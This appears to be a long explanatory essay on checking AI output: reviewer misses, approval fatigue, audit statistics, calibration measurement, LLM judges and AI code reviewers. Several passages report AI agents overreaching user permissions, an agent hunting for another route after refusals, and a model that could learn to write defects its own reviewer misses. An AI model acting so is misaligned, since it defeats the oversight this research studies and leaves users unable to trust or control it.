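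Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects in their tasks and the six beginners caught 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

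Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. I would not rely on the size of that drop, because those 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that the researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors.

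In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers skimp on a draft because they have weighed the risk and have better uses for their time. Most of the programmers who missed a defect, by contrast, thought there was nothing to find. Hiring more reviewers would help in the first case by easing the demands on each reviewer's time, but it would do little for someone who is already confident that the work has no defects.

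### Rare defects

People also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show this *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) measured it among students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those pictures.

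Taking a majority vote among several people made things worse here, though it usually helps. If each person spots a target with probability $p$, and they err independently, a majority of three spots it with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. With $p$ at 0.489, that is 0.484, and with seven people it is about 0.476. Majority voting strengthens the typical person's tendency, which here was slightly more likely to be a miss than a catch. Requiring only one flag out of three would do better, since the same three people would catch up to 87% of the targets, though they would also raise more false alarms.

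Some of this reluctance to flag is sensible. If nine pictures in ten are healthy, a doubtful one is probably healthy too, and a checker who only wants to be right as often as possible should call it healthy. But the reluctance does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with cancer and many software defects.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. These images were mixed with others that had known answers, which gave the users feedback. For some users 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, and for others 50%. Users with the 20% feedback missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. Users with the 50% feedback missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged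 more healthy ones, although the images that needed labels were the same.

The best result came from asking users for probabilities instead of yes or no, averaging nine answers per image, and correcting the averages for the users' known tendency to guess too low. This cut misses to about 9% with false alarms at about 3%.

If the effect carries over to AI output, the remaining errors will become harder for people to catch as AI improves. A team could respond by planting known defects among the drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. However, nobody in these experiments was reviewing code, which differs from a picture of a cell because a reviewer can run it.

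### Repeated approvals

Many AI agents ask for permission before they delete a file, send a message or run a command. Someone who has approved the last fifty requests may approve the next one without reading it, a habit known as *approval fatigue*. Other users turn the requests off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that weak human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. People mostly write reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often approval fails.

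The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful and clicking through familiar prompts when short of time. Refusing can also be more work than approving. When one practitioner turned down several requests, the agent kept looking for another way, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. The paper warns designers not to treat a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, because the user may just be tired or in a hurry.

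*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) bears on whether fewer prompts would make people read more carefully. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second had a model review the actions. The third set standing rules in advance (always allow, always ask, or never allow) for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

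The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action. Most had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, so the agent still left those decisions to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions the agent carried out in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt.

Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, so Yan's experiment gives little evidence about what happens after hundreds. It does show that people who aren't tired still approve things they shouldn't, and that cutting the number of prompts by 40% is not enough to prevent this.

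### Making checks cheaper

In Bartolucci and Vivo's rule, doubling $\kappa$ halves the threshold even if the value of time stays the same. So anything that helps a reviewer find errors faster should reduce the number that get through. Lijo cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that gives some experimental support for this reasoning. It found that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what is at stake. On that account, *overreliance*, accepting AI output that is wrong, is partly a response to how tedious checking is.

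But people may use easier checking to save time rather than to catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three user studies on how to show people what an agent has done, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Participants given a long log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. If easier checking also makes people trust the AI more, the added trust can cancel out the benefit.

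Designers can make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance, but people liked them less than easier interfaces. Reviewers with long queues have even more reason to dislike these measures, because they add time to each review.

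Feedback may also help. Between the two rounds of their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent defects that participants caught rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase. Participants' confidence predicted no better than before whether they had caught the defect.

### Do real review queues behave like the model?

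Open-source projects offer a partial test, because maintainers can't easily add reviewers when more code arrives. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during the first seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

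Bartolucci and Vivo would predict both the longer waits and the lighter checks. Complacency would also produce lighter checks, and so would better code, since all four of the main agents received updates that year. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habituation because comments declined as approvals rose, but this is weak evidence, since reviewers also have less to say about good code. In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that the comments people did write stayed as specific and varied as before. Only data on the defects that reviewers missed could settle which explanation is right, and neither study has any.

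At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, by contrast, reviews became slower, but reviewers also left more comments and asked for changes about twice as often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a mixture of the two patterns at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. AI pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Across the whole company, though, human review thinned out, and much of it moved to automated tools.

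The findings of He and colleagues fit the model quite well. At any moment, a reviewer who follows the rule reviews a riskier draft for longer than a safer one. As the queue grows, the same reviewer gives less time to both. AI pull requests can therefore get more attention than others while attention declines overall.

Chen and Stratton's results fit the model less well, because scrutiny of the average pull request went up. The most likely explanation is that the model holds team size fixed, while these firms moved a lot of labour into review. If a firm facing the riskier mix of drafts from the example above adds enough reviewers to keep the price of their time at 0.426, the threshold stays at 0.106. The average review then lengthens from 32 minutes to about 54, instead of shrinking to 21. A firm that has suffered outages may also give more weight to escaped errors, which lowers the threshold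 too.

Researchers may disagree partly because they count different things. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier studies that found most pull requests from agents get no review, but that have conflicting results on whether AI pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones. An average over reviewed pull requests leaves out the ones that reviewers let through unread.

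Overloaded reviewers also report pushing work back to whoever sent it, a response the model leaves out. Some survey respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) now refuse to review large AI-generated rewrites in one go, or want evidence that the code works and a person who will take responsibility for it before they look closely. About 6% had cut back on teaching, giving shorter, checklist-like replies to code that looked like unedited AI output. Pushing work back protects reviewers' time, but only those with the power to refuse can do it.

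About 9% used AI to take a first look. It is unclear whether this reduces their workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI for review. Those who had were slightly more likely to report difficulty with the volume of reviews. Interviews suggest that the difficulty came first and led them to try AI. But the tools also create some work, because most developers check whether the AI's comments are valid.

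Employees may have less freedom to refuse. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes a panel discussion in which people from industry said that a report's writer used to do about 80% of the work and its reviewer 20%, and that AI had reversed the proportions. Someone can now generate a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour and pass it to an expert who needs hours to correct it. Some reviewers admitted that they sometimes let problems pass. These are impressions from a panel, not measurements, but they suggest that the problem grows over time, as experts burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who replace them are readier to trust the AI and sign its work off quickly. In the model's terms, the team loses $\kappa$ as well as hours, so the threshold rises again.

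## How many checks does it take to show that errors are rare?

Even a reviewer who never misses a defect can learn only a limited amount from a sample. If 100 randomly chosen outputs are all sound, the error rate is probably low, but a system that gets one output in 100 wrong would pass the same test 37% of the time.

### The rule of three

If a fraction $p$ of all outputs is defective, $n$ independent random checks all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

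$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ checks that find no errors, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/n$. If the rate were any higher, $n$ checks would all come back clean less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975.

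Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours, or about three months for one full-time reviewer. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes ten times as long. The size of the batch hardly matters, since 3,000 checks support the same bound for 100,000 outputs as for ten million.

A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the target, 3,000 checks will find no errors only 22% of the time. An auditor who wants to allow for one error has to plan about 4,700 checks.

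A clean result can still be useful when it falls short of 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean safety test should shift belief between two possible rates of harmful output, one twice the other. With 520 test prompts, the size of a widely used set, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

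Better tests help more than additional ones. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a testing campaign gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign gets no harmful output, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would give when unsafe models produce harmful output on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. To rely on this evidence, the auditor needs to know how well the campaign separates safe models from unsafe ones.

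The rule of three assumes that the checker catches every defect in the items it checks. If its recall is $r$, the bound becomes $3/(rn)$. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught about 39% of silent defects. With reviewers like that, 3,000 clean checks would only show that the error rate is below about 0.25%.

The checks also have to be independent. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn competition mathematics problems into small programs, each of which can produce many new problems with answers. Experts audited 209 of the new problems and found no errors, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But the 209 problems came from only 149 programs, and a mistake in a program could affect every problem it produces. Counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0%.

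A bound also doesn't carry over to a different kind of output. When Cheng and colleagues had the model make the problems harder instead of just varying them, the experts accepted only 75% at the first audit.

### Estimating a rate and finding the errors

An audit can measure an error rate quite well and still leave most of the errors in place. In an experiment in *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), AI agents wrote and revised research papers, adding or changing 1,192 numbers. The researchers took a random sample of 300 and had two models check each number against the raw data. The models agreed on 13 errors, or about 4%. If the sample is typical, the other 892 numbers contain about 39 more, but the audit doesn't identify them.

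A *random audit*, a full check of outputs chosen by chance, is a slow way to find errors. To catch half of them, an auditor should expect to check half of the outputs. An audit can reveal that a check that takes less effort is missing errors, but it removes only the errors in the outputs sampled.

Nguyen and Bagci checked every number by machine to find individual errors. The agent had to write a few lines of code that recomputed each number from the data, and a program ran that code after every edit. This removed every error the researchers had planted, and each check usually took less than a second. But the program can't check whether the code computes what the sentence describes. An agent could count 14 data series where the text means 12 distinct ones, and the number would pass.

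### Partial checks of long documents

A reader often wants to know whether a particular document is free of errors, but a reviewer may have time to check only a few of its claims. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much trust a document deserves after it passes such a check.

Suppose a document makes $n$ claims, and that it is either entirely sound or contains $f$ false ones. A reviewer checks $b$ claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true. A bad document passes with probability

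$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}},$$

the share of all possible samples that miss every false claim. If the reader initially thought the document was sound with probability $p$, the probability after a pass is

$$\text{PVP} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

Bańka and Chudziak call this the *predictive value of a pass*. Suppose a reader is initially 50% confident that a document is good, a bad document contains two false claims, and a reviewer checks five claims. In a ten-claim document, the reviewer misses both false claims 22% of the time, so a pass raises the reader's confidence to 82%. In an 80-claim document, the reviewer misses both 88% of the time, so a pass raises confidence only to 53%.

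The formula also gives the number of checks a reader needs. If relying on a bad document costs four times as much as a good one is worth, the reader should accept only at a confidence of 80% or more. Starting from 50%, that requires $q$ to be at most 0.25. With two false claims in a bad document,

$$q = \frac{(n-b)(n-b-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For 80 claims, 39 checks give 0.260 and 40 checks give 0.247, so the reviewer has to check 40.

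| Claims in the document | Checks for 80% confidence | Checks for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents they assembled from a fact-checking benchmark, and the results closely matched the formula. A close match was almost certain because they chose the claims at random and used the benchmark's labels as a perfect checker. The test doesn't show whether the formula fits real documents.

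Passing a five-claim check gives less confidence in a longer document, but how much less depends on whether longer documents are more likely to contain errors. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims in bad documents false at every length, confidence after a pass fell only from 82% to 76% as documents grew from 10 claims to 80. But they kept the reader's starting confidence at 50% throughout, which is hard to justify if every additional claim is another chance to go wrong. If each claim is false with probability 1%, independently of the others, checking five claims gives no information about the rest. A 10-claim document that passes then has no false claims with probability $0.99^5$, or 95%, and an 80-claim document with probability $0.99^{75}$, or 47%.

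### The verification tax

Finding errors would be much easier if an AI system's stated confidence showed where they were. A reviewer could skip the answers the system was 99% sure of and read the ones it was 70% sure of. This is safe only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Testing calibration requires *labels*, answers already known to be right or wrong.

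The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. An auditor groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the sizes of the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, that group has a gap of 0.10.

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) asks how accurately anyone can measure this from $m$ labels when the model's error rate is $\varepsilon$. The answer depends on $L$, the maximum rate at which the gap can change with confidence. With $L = 2$, for example, the gaps at 90% and 91% confidence can differ by at most two percentage points.

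The auditor has to decide how many groups to use. With $B$ groups, each covers a range of confidence $1/B$ wide. Overconfidence in one part of the range can cancel underconfidence in another, which causes an error of up to about $L/B$. Narrower groups avoid this but contain fewer labels each, so chance adds an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, and the remaining error is about

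$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Wang proves that no other method does better in the worst case, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. The measurement error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels.

On MMLU, a benchmark with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, a model with an error rate of 16% and an $L$ of 1.4 has a floor of about 0.025. (Wang's text gives 0.028, but the formula and one of the paper's tables give 0.025.) At an error rate of 5%, the floor falls to about 0.017, so calibration becomes easier to measure in absolute terms as models improve. But the floor grows relative to the error rate, from about a sixth of it to a third.

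The number of labels also depends on whether the auditor wants to detect miscalibration or measure its size. Detecting miscalibration as large as the error rate takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ labels. With fewer, the auditor would expect to see less than one error and would have almost no evidence. Measuring calibration error to within a fixed fraction of the error rate takes a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The table uses $L = 1$ and omits constants.

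| Error rate | Labels to detect miscalibration as large as the error rate | Labels to measure calibration error to within half the error rate | Labels to measure it to within one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 800 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 1,000 |

Wang's summary is that better models are harder to audit. That is true relative to the error rate but not in absolute terms, as the last column shows. An auditor may care more about the relative figure, because a measurement accurate to within one percentage point is of little use when the model is wrong one time in 1,000.

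These numbers are also specific to calibration. At an error rate of 0.1%, an auditor who only wants to estimate the error rate itself to within half its value needs about 15,000 labels rather than eight million.

Choosing what to test can reduce the number of labels needed. Wang proposes using half of the labels across a range of confidence levels to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each, and the other half at levels where the direction is clear. Calibration error averages the *sizes* of the gaps, so random noise in a group looks like a real gap. Once the direction is known, positive and negative noise can cancel out. According to Wang, the remaining error is then about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which does not depend on $L$, and the number of labels needed falls from eight million to about 4,000.

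Wang's proof of this is incomplete. It assumes that the gap can be close to zero only over a narrow range of confidence, but $L$ limits only how quickly the gap can change. A model could therefore be slightly miscalibrated at every confidence level, with the direction unclear throughout. The method did work well on three real models, measuring calibration error to within about 0.01 from 2,000 labels. All three had large calibration errors, between 0.12 and 0.26, so the direction was probably easier to find than it would be for a nearly calibrated model.

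### Can an LLM judge replace the labels?

Labels are expensive, but Wang argues that using an LLM judge to mark the answers without any true labels provides no information about calibration, however capable the judge is.

The proof uses two hypothetical worlds in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence and the judge returns the same verdicts. The model is perfectly calibrated in one world and nearly always wrong in the other. Any estimate based on the judge's verdicts is the same in both worlds, so in at least one of them it must be off by at least half the difference between the two true values.

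This worst-case result assumes nothing about how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth. A judge that knows the subject would probably return different verdicts if nearly all the answers were wrong. The same proof would apply to a human expert marking an exam without an answer key, and many "true" labels come from experts' marks. The proof does establish that an auditor can't tell from verdicts alone whether a judge is any good, and needs some labels or an assumption about the judge.

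Wang's experiments don't show that judges are uninformative either. They tested whether a model's own confidence predicted the size of its calibration gap. On MMLU, the three correlations were between 0.39 and 0.53, and two were not statistically significant. Correlations that large usually miss significance because there are few data points, so the two nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the true correlation is zero.

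Real judges range from fairly informative to nearly useless. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with computed answers to questions about solar cell materials. Without seeing the computed answers, Claude Opus had a kappa of 0.557, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two small open models scored about 0.1. One of them, Qwen3-8B, judged 62.1% of the answers correct when only 20.4% were.

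An auditor can correct for a bad judge whose error rates are known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's quality. In the simplest version of this idea, if the judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $u$ of wrong ones, and $s$ is the share it accepts overall, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{s - u}{t - u}.$$

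Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers ($u$) and, going by the other figures, about 78% of the correct ones. The formula then converts its overall acceptance rate of 62.1% into an estimate that roughly 20% of the answers were correct. If the auditor had put $u$ at 55% instead of 58%, the estimate would have been 31%. A weak judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones, so the formula's denominator is small and small errors in $u$ change the result a lot. Estimating $u$ precisely takes human labels, which other tasks may need too.

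If several judges make their mistakes independently, it is possible to estimate their reliability without labels. Suppose judges A and B agree on 82% of outputs, and each agrees with judge C on 74%. If all three do better than chance, and each is as accurate on sound outputs as on defective ones, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A and B and 80% for C. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind for groups of language models. Independence is a strong assumption for models with similar training, though. If A and B agree because they make the same mistakes, the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

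### Does the cost grow exponentially with the number of steps?

AI agents often work in many steps, each using the result of the one before. Wang claims that the number of labels needed to check calibration grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can magnify a small difference up to $L$ times, $K$ steps can magnify it up to $L^K$ times, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion. With $L = 2$ and ten steps, that is 1,024 times as many labels.

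The calculation assumes that every step magnifies differences as much as it can, and that these effects compound. Wang derives $L^K$ (plus one) as an upper limit on how sensitive the whole pipeline can be, then treats it as the pipeline's actual sensitivity. Wang acknowledges that steps that dampen differences would reduce the number of labels needed. The output of steps that use search or other tools can change abruptly, which makes $L$ infinite, and the theory then implies that no number of labels is enough.

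The evidence for exponential growth comes from simulations of up to five steps. In the only test with real models, Wang chained two models together and found that $L$ rose from 1.41 to 3.05, which would mean that measuring calibration takes a little more than twice as much checking. A single comparison can't show whether the growth is exponential.

An auditor who only wants to know how often the final result is wrong doesn't face this problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean checks of final results put the error rate below 0.1%, whether the agent took one step or 20. If an error in any of ten steps can spoil the result, an auditor who checks the steps separately can support the same bound with 3,000 clean checks of each step, or 30,000 in all.

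More steps can even reduce the number of tests needed, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) found for a different kind of audit. These audits test whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, so a clean result means that the agent failed every time. Suppose an auditor wants to show with 95% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the task has one step, the paper's formula requires about 30,000 clean tests. If it has four steps and every failure sends the agent back to the start, 32 clean tests are enough, eight for each step, because the agent has to get through all four in a row. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the total rises to about 420.

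These savings hold only if the agent has no other route to its goal and does no better at any step in real use than in the tests. The tests can't confirm either condition.

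## What do automated checkers catch, and what do they miss?

A test suite or a proof checker gives a definite answer, but only about the properties somebody specified. An LLM judge can look for defects nobody anticipated, but it misses some and reports others that don't exist. To measure how often, researchers give checkers work with known defects and count how many the checkers flag.

### What tests and fixed rules settle

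SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents, pairs real bug reports with tests and counts a bug as fixed if the agent's proposed fix passes them. A later project, SWE-ABS, created stronger tests for the same bugs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that, across 39 agents, 18.6% of the proposed fixes that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones.

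The stronger tests sometimes give wrong results too. SWE-ABS derived them from the official fix, so a test may require a detail that the bug report never mentions. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that had failed a stronger test and judged eight to be correct. Seven of these had failed because the test required a detail such as a specific helper function name or message wording, and one because the test was broken. They also rechecked 30 patches that had passed every test and found that three mishandled an input that no test had covered.

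When AI writes the tests as well as the code, the tests may be the weaker part. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude wrote code on 105 occasions, and test runs exposed an error on 15 of them. Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the code, and three occurred because Claude had changed the code correctly but failed to update the tests. These counts leave out any defect that the tests missed.

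In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) compared fixed rules with LLM judges. In their system, AI agents reconfigure a computer network, and software then collects a dossier of router readings to show that the change worked. The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four versions of each, with one defect in each version: an outdated snapshot, output from an undeclared command, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw output. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 defective dossiers. A fixed rule rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

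The rule had a big advantage because Zhang and colleagues wrote it for those four kinds of defect. The system's ordinary rules didn't cover them and had let all 24 through. In a separate experiment, the defects were readings that were stale, substituted or from the wrong router, which the ordinary rules did cover. Those rules rejected all 27 bad dossiers, while a check that looked only at the content accepted them all. A rule is therefore very reliable against defects that somebody has anticipated, but useless against others.

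The judges' failure is striking, although neither was a leading model and the 24 dossiers came from only six situations. Repeating the check did not help, since each judge assessed every dossier three times and never changed its verdict.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Much of the checking that teams want from AI is code review, where nobody can write a rule for every possible defect. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, CriticGPT. It caught more planted bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. It reviewed single ChatGPT answers, whereas a developer needs to know whether a change fits into a large program.

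*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's later AI reviewer checks every pull request inside the company and that by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside users.

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the *diff*, the lines a change adds and removes, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. GPT-5 found many important problems this way but also raised many false alarms. For example, if a change removes a check for missing data from one function, a reviewer can't tell from the diff alone whether another part of the program already makes the same check, so it risks either raising a false alarm or missing a crash. With access to the whole repository, it can open the files that call the function. If it can also run code, it can call the function with missing data and see what happens.

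Giving a checker more information can raise both recall and precision, while moving its threshold improves one at the expense of the other. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical defects and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

A bug at Anthropic also suggests that context matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that should have cleared its coding agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but also cleared it on every later turn. The agent therefore kept forgetting why it was doing things. The bug got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. When Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the same pull requests with all the relevant repositories available, Claude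 Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not, so context alone was not enough.

### When is a comment worth showing?

An AI reviewer's instructions also affect what it reports. Asking GPT-5 for every possible issue produces a long list with high recall and low precision, while asking only for serious bugs it is sure of raises precision and lowers recall. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time.

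Trębacz and colleagues express this as the expected value of a comment,

$$P S - V - (1-P)F,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the comment is right, $S$ is the cost it saves if it is right, $V$ is the cost of verifying it, and $F$ is the further cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if this is positive, which means that

$$P > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, verifying it takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Showing the comment breaks even when its chance of being correct is $15/70$, or about 21%. For a bug that would waste ten hours, the threshold drops to 2.5%, so even a comment that is probably wrong can be worth showing. For a blemish that would waste ten minutes, it rises to 75%. A correct comment that saves less than the five minutes needed to verify it is never worth showing.

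Verification can take much longer than five minutes. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalls comments that looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. If a comment takes an hour to verify and the bug would waste an hour, the comment has no value even if it is certainly right. An AI reviewer can shorten verification by attaching evidence, such as a failing test.

The formula scores individual comments and doesn't measure recall, so an AI reviewer that makes one excellent comment and misses nine defects still gets a positive total.

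### Checkers for training and checkers for people

OpenAI also uses automated checkers to train the models that write code, but with the opposite priorities. A false alarm during training doesn't interrupt a developer, so Trębacz and colleagues want the training checker to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is oversensitive. The training checker can also use extra information about what the task requires, whereas a deployed AI reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended.

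They warn that a single checker might do both jobs badly. A coding model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may learn to write overcautious or oddly stylised code, which people find frustrating to work with.

A checker used to train a model must also give scores the model can learn from. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that even a perfectly accurate checker can stall learning. For example, a checker might always rank the better of two programs higher but score them 0.501 and 0.500. That ranking is enough for someone choosing between the programs, but a model in training learns almost nothing from so small a difference. *Aletheia* therefore tests separately whether its checkers can pick the one correct program from a list and whether they can put the whole list in order.

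### What deployment figures show

OpenAI's AI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages only roughly measure how useful the comments were, because developers sometimes ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and they may care less about polishing code they didn't write. None of these figures measures how many defects the AI reviewer missed.

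The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it could learn to produce defects that it fails to detect. To watch for this, Trębacz and colleagues also compare how often the AI reviewer raises useful points about AI-written and human-written code, and they judge it similarly effective on both. But if comments on AI-written code became rarer, the code might have improved, or its defects might have become harder to detect.

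Telling these apart requires known defects. Trębacz and colleagues tested a newer AI reviewer on problems that an earlier one had found and people had confirmed. It caught a large share of the serious problems while using a small fraction of the computing that had gone into writing the code. As they cut its thinking budget, however, its recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

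This test set probably overstates recall because it contains only defects that somebody had already found. For example, the earlier AI reviewer might have found 40 of 100 defects. If the new one catches 36 of those 40 but only 10 of the other 60, its measured recall is 90% but its true recall is 46%. The test also can't show whether any new problems the AI reviewer reports are real.

Anthropic's figures show that engineers may reject very few of an automated reviewer's findings even when automated review misses many bugs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, describes a system in which a team of AI agents looks for bugs in each pull request. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of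 its own code* reports a retrospective analysis in which automated review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were probably harder to catch than average, since they had escaped the checks in place at the time.

### Recall on known defects

Bugs planted in small programs are the easiest to catch. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs, but they also rejected 14% to 16% of the sound ones. If 10% of the programs were buggy, more than half of the rejections would be mistakes.

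*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. They reviewed the pull request that had introduced each bug, without being told there was one. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the rest were found afterwards. Counting only its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later. The lower figure is more relevant to a team that already has human reviewers, because it shows what an AI reviewer could add.

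Three other studies also used real bugs:

- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into large programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw.
- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced 174 SWE-bench bugs back to the pull requests that had introduced them. Most of the models they tested were older or smaller.
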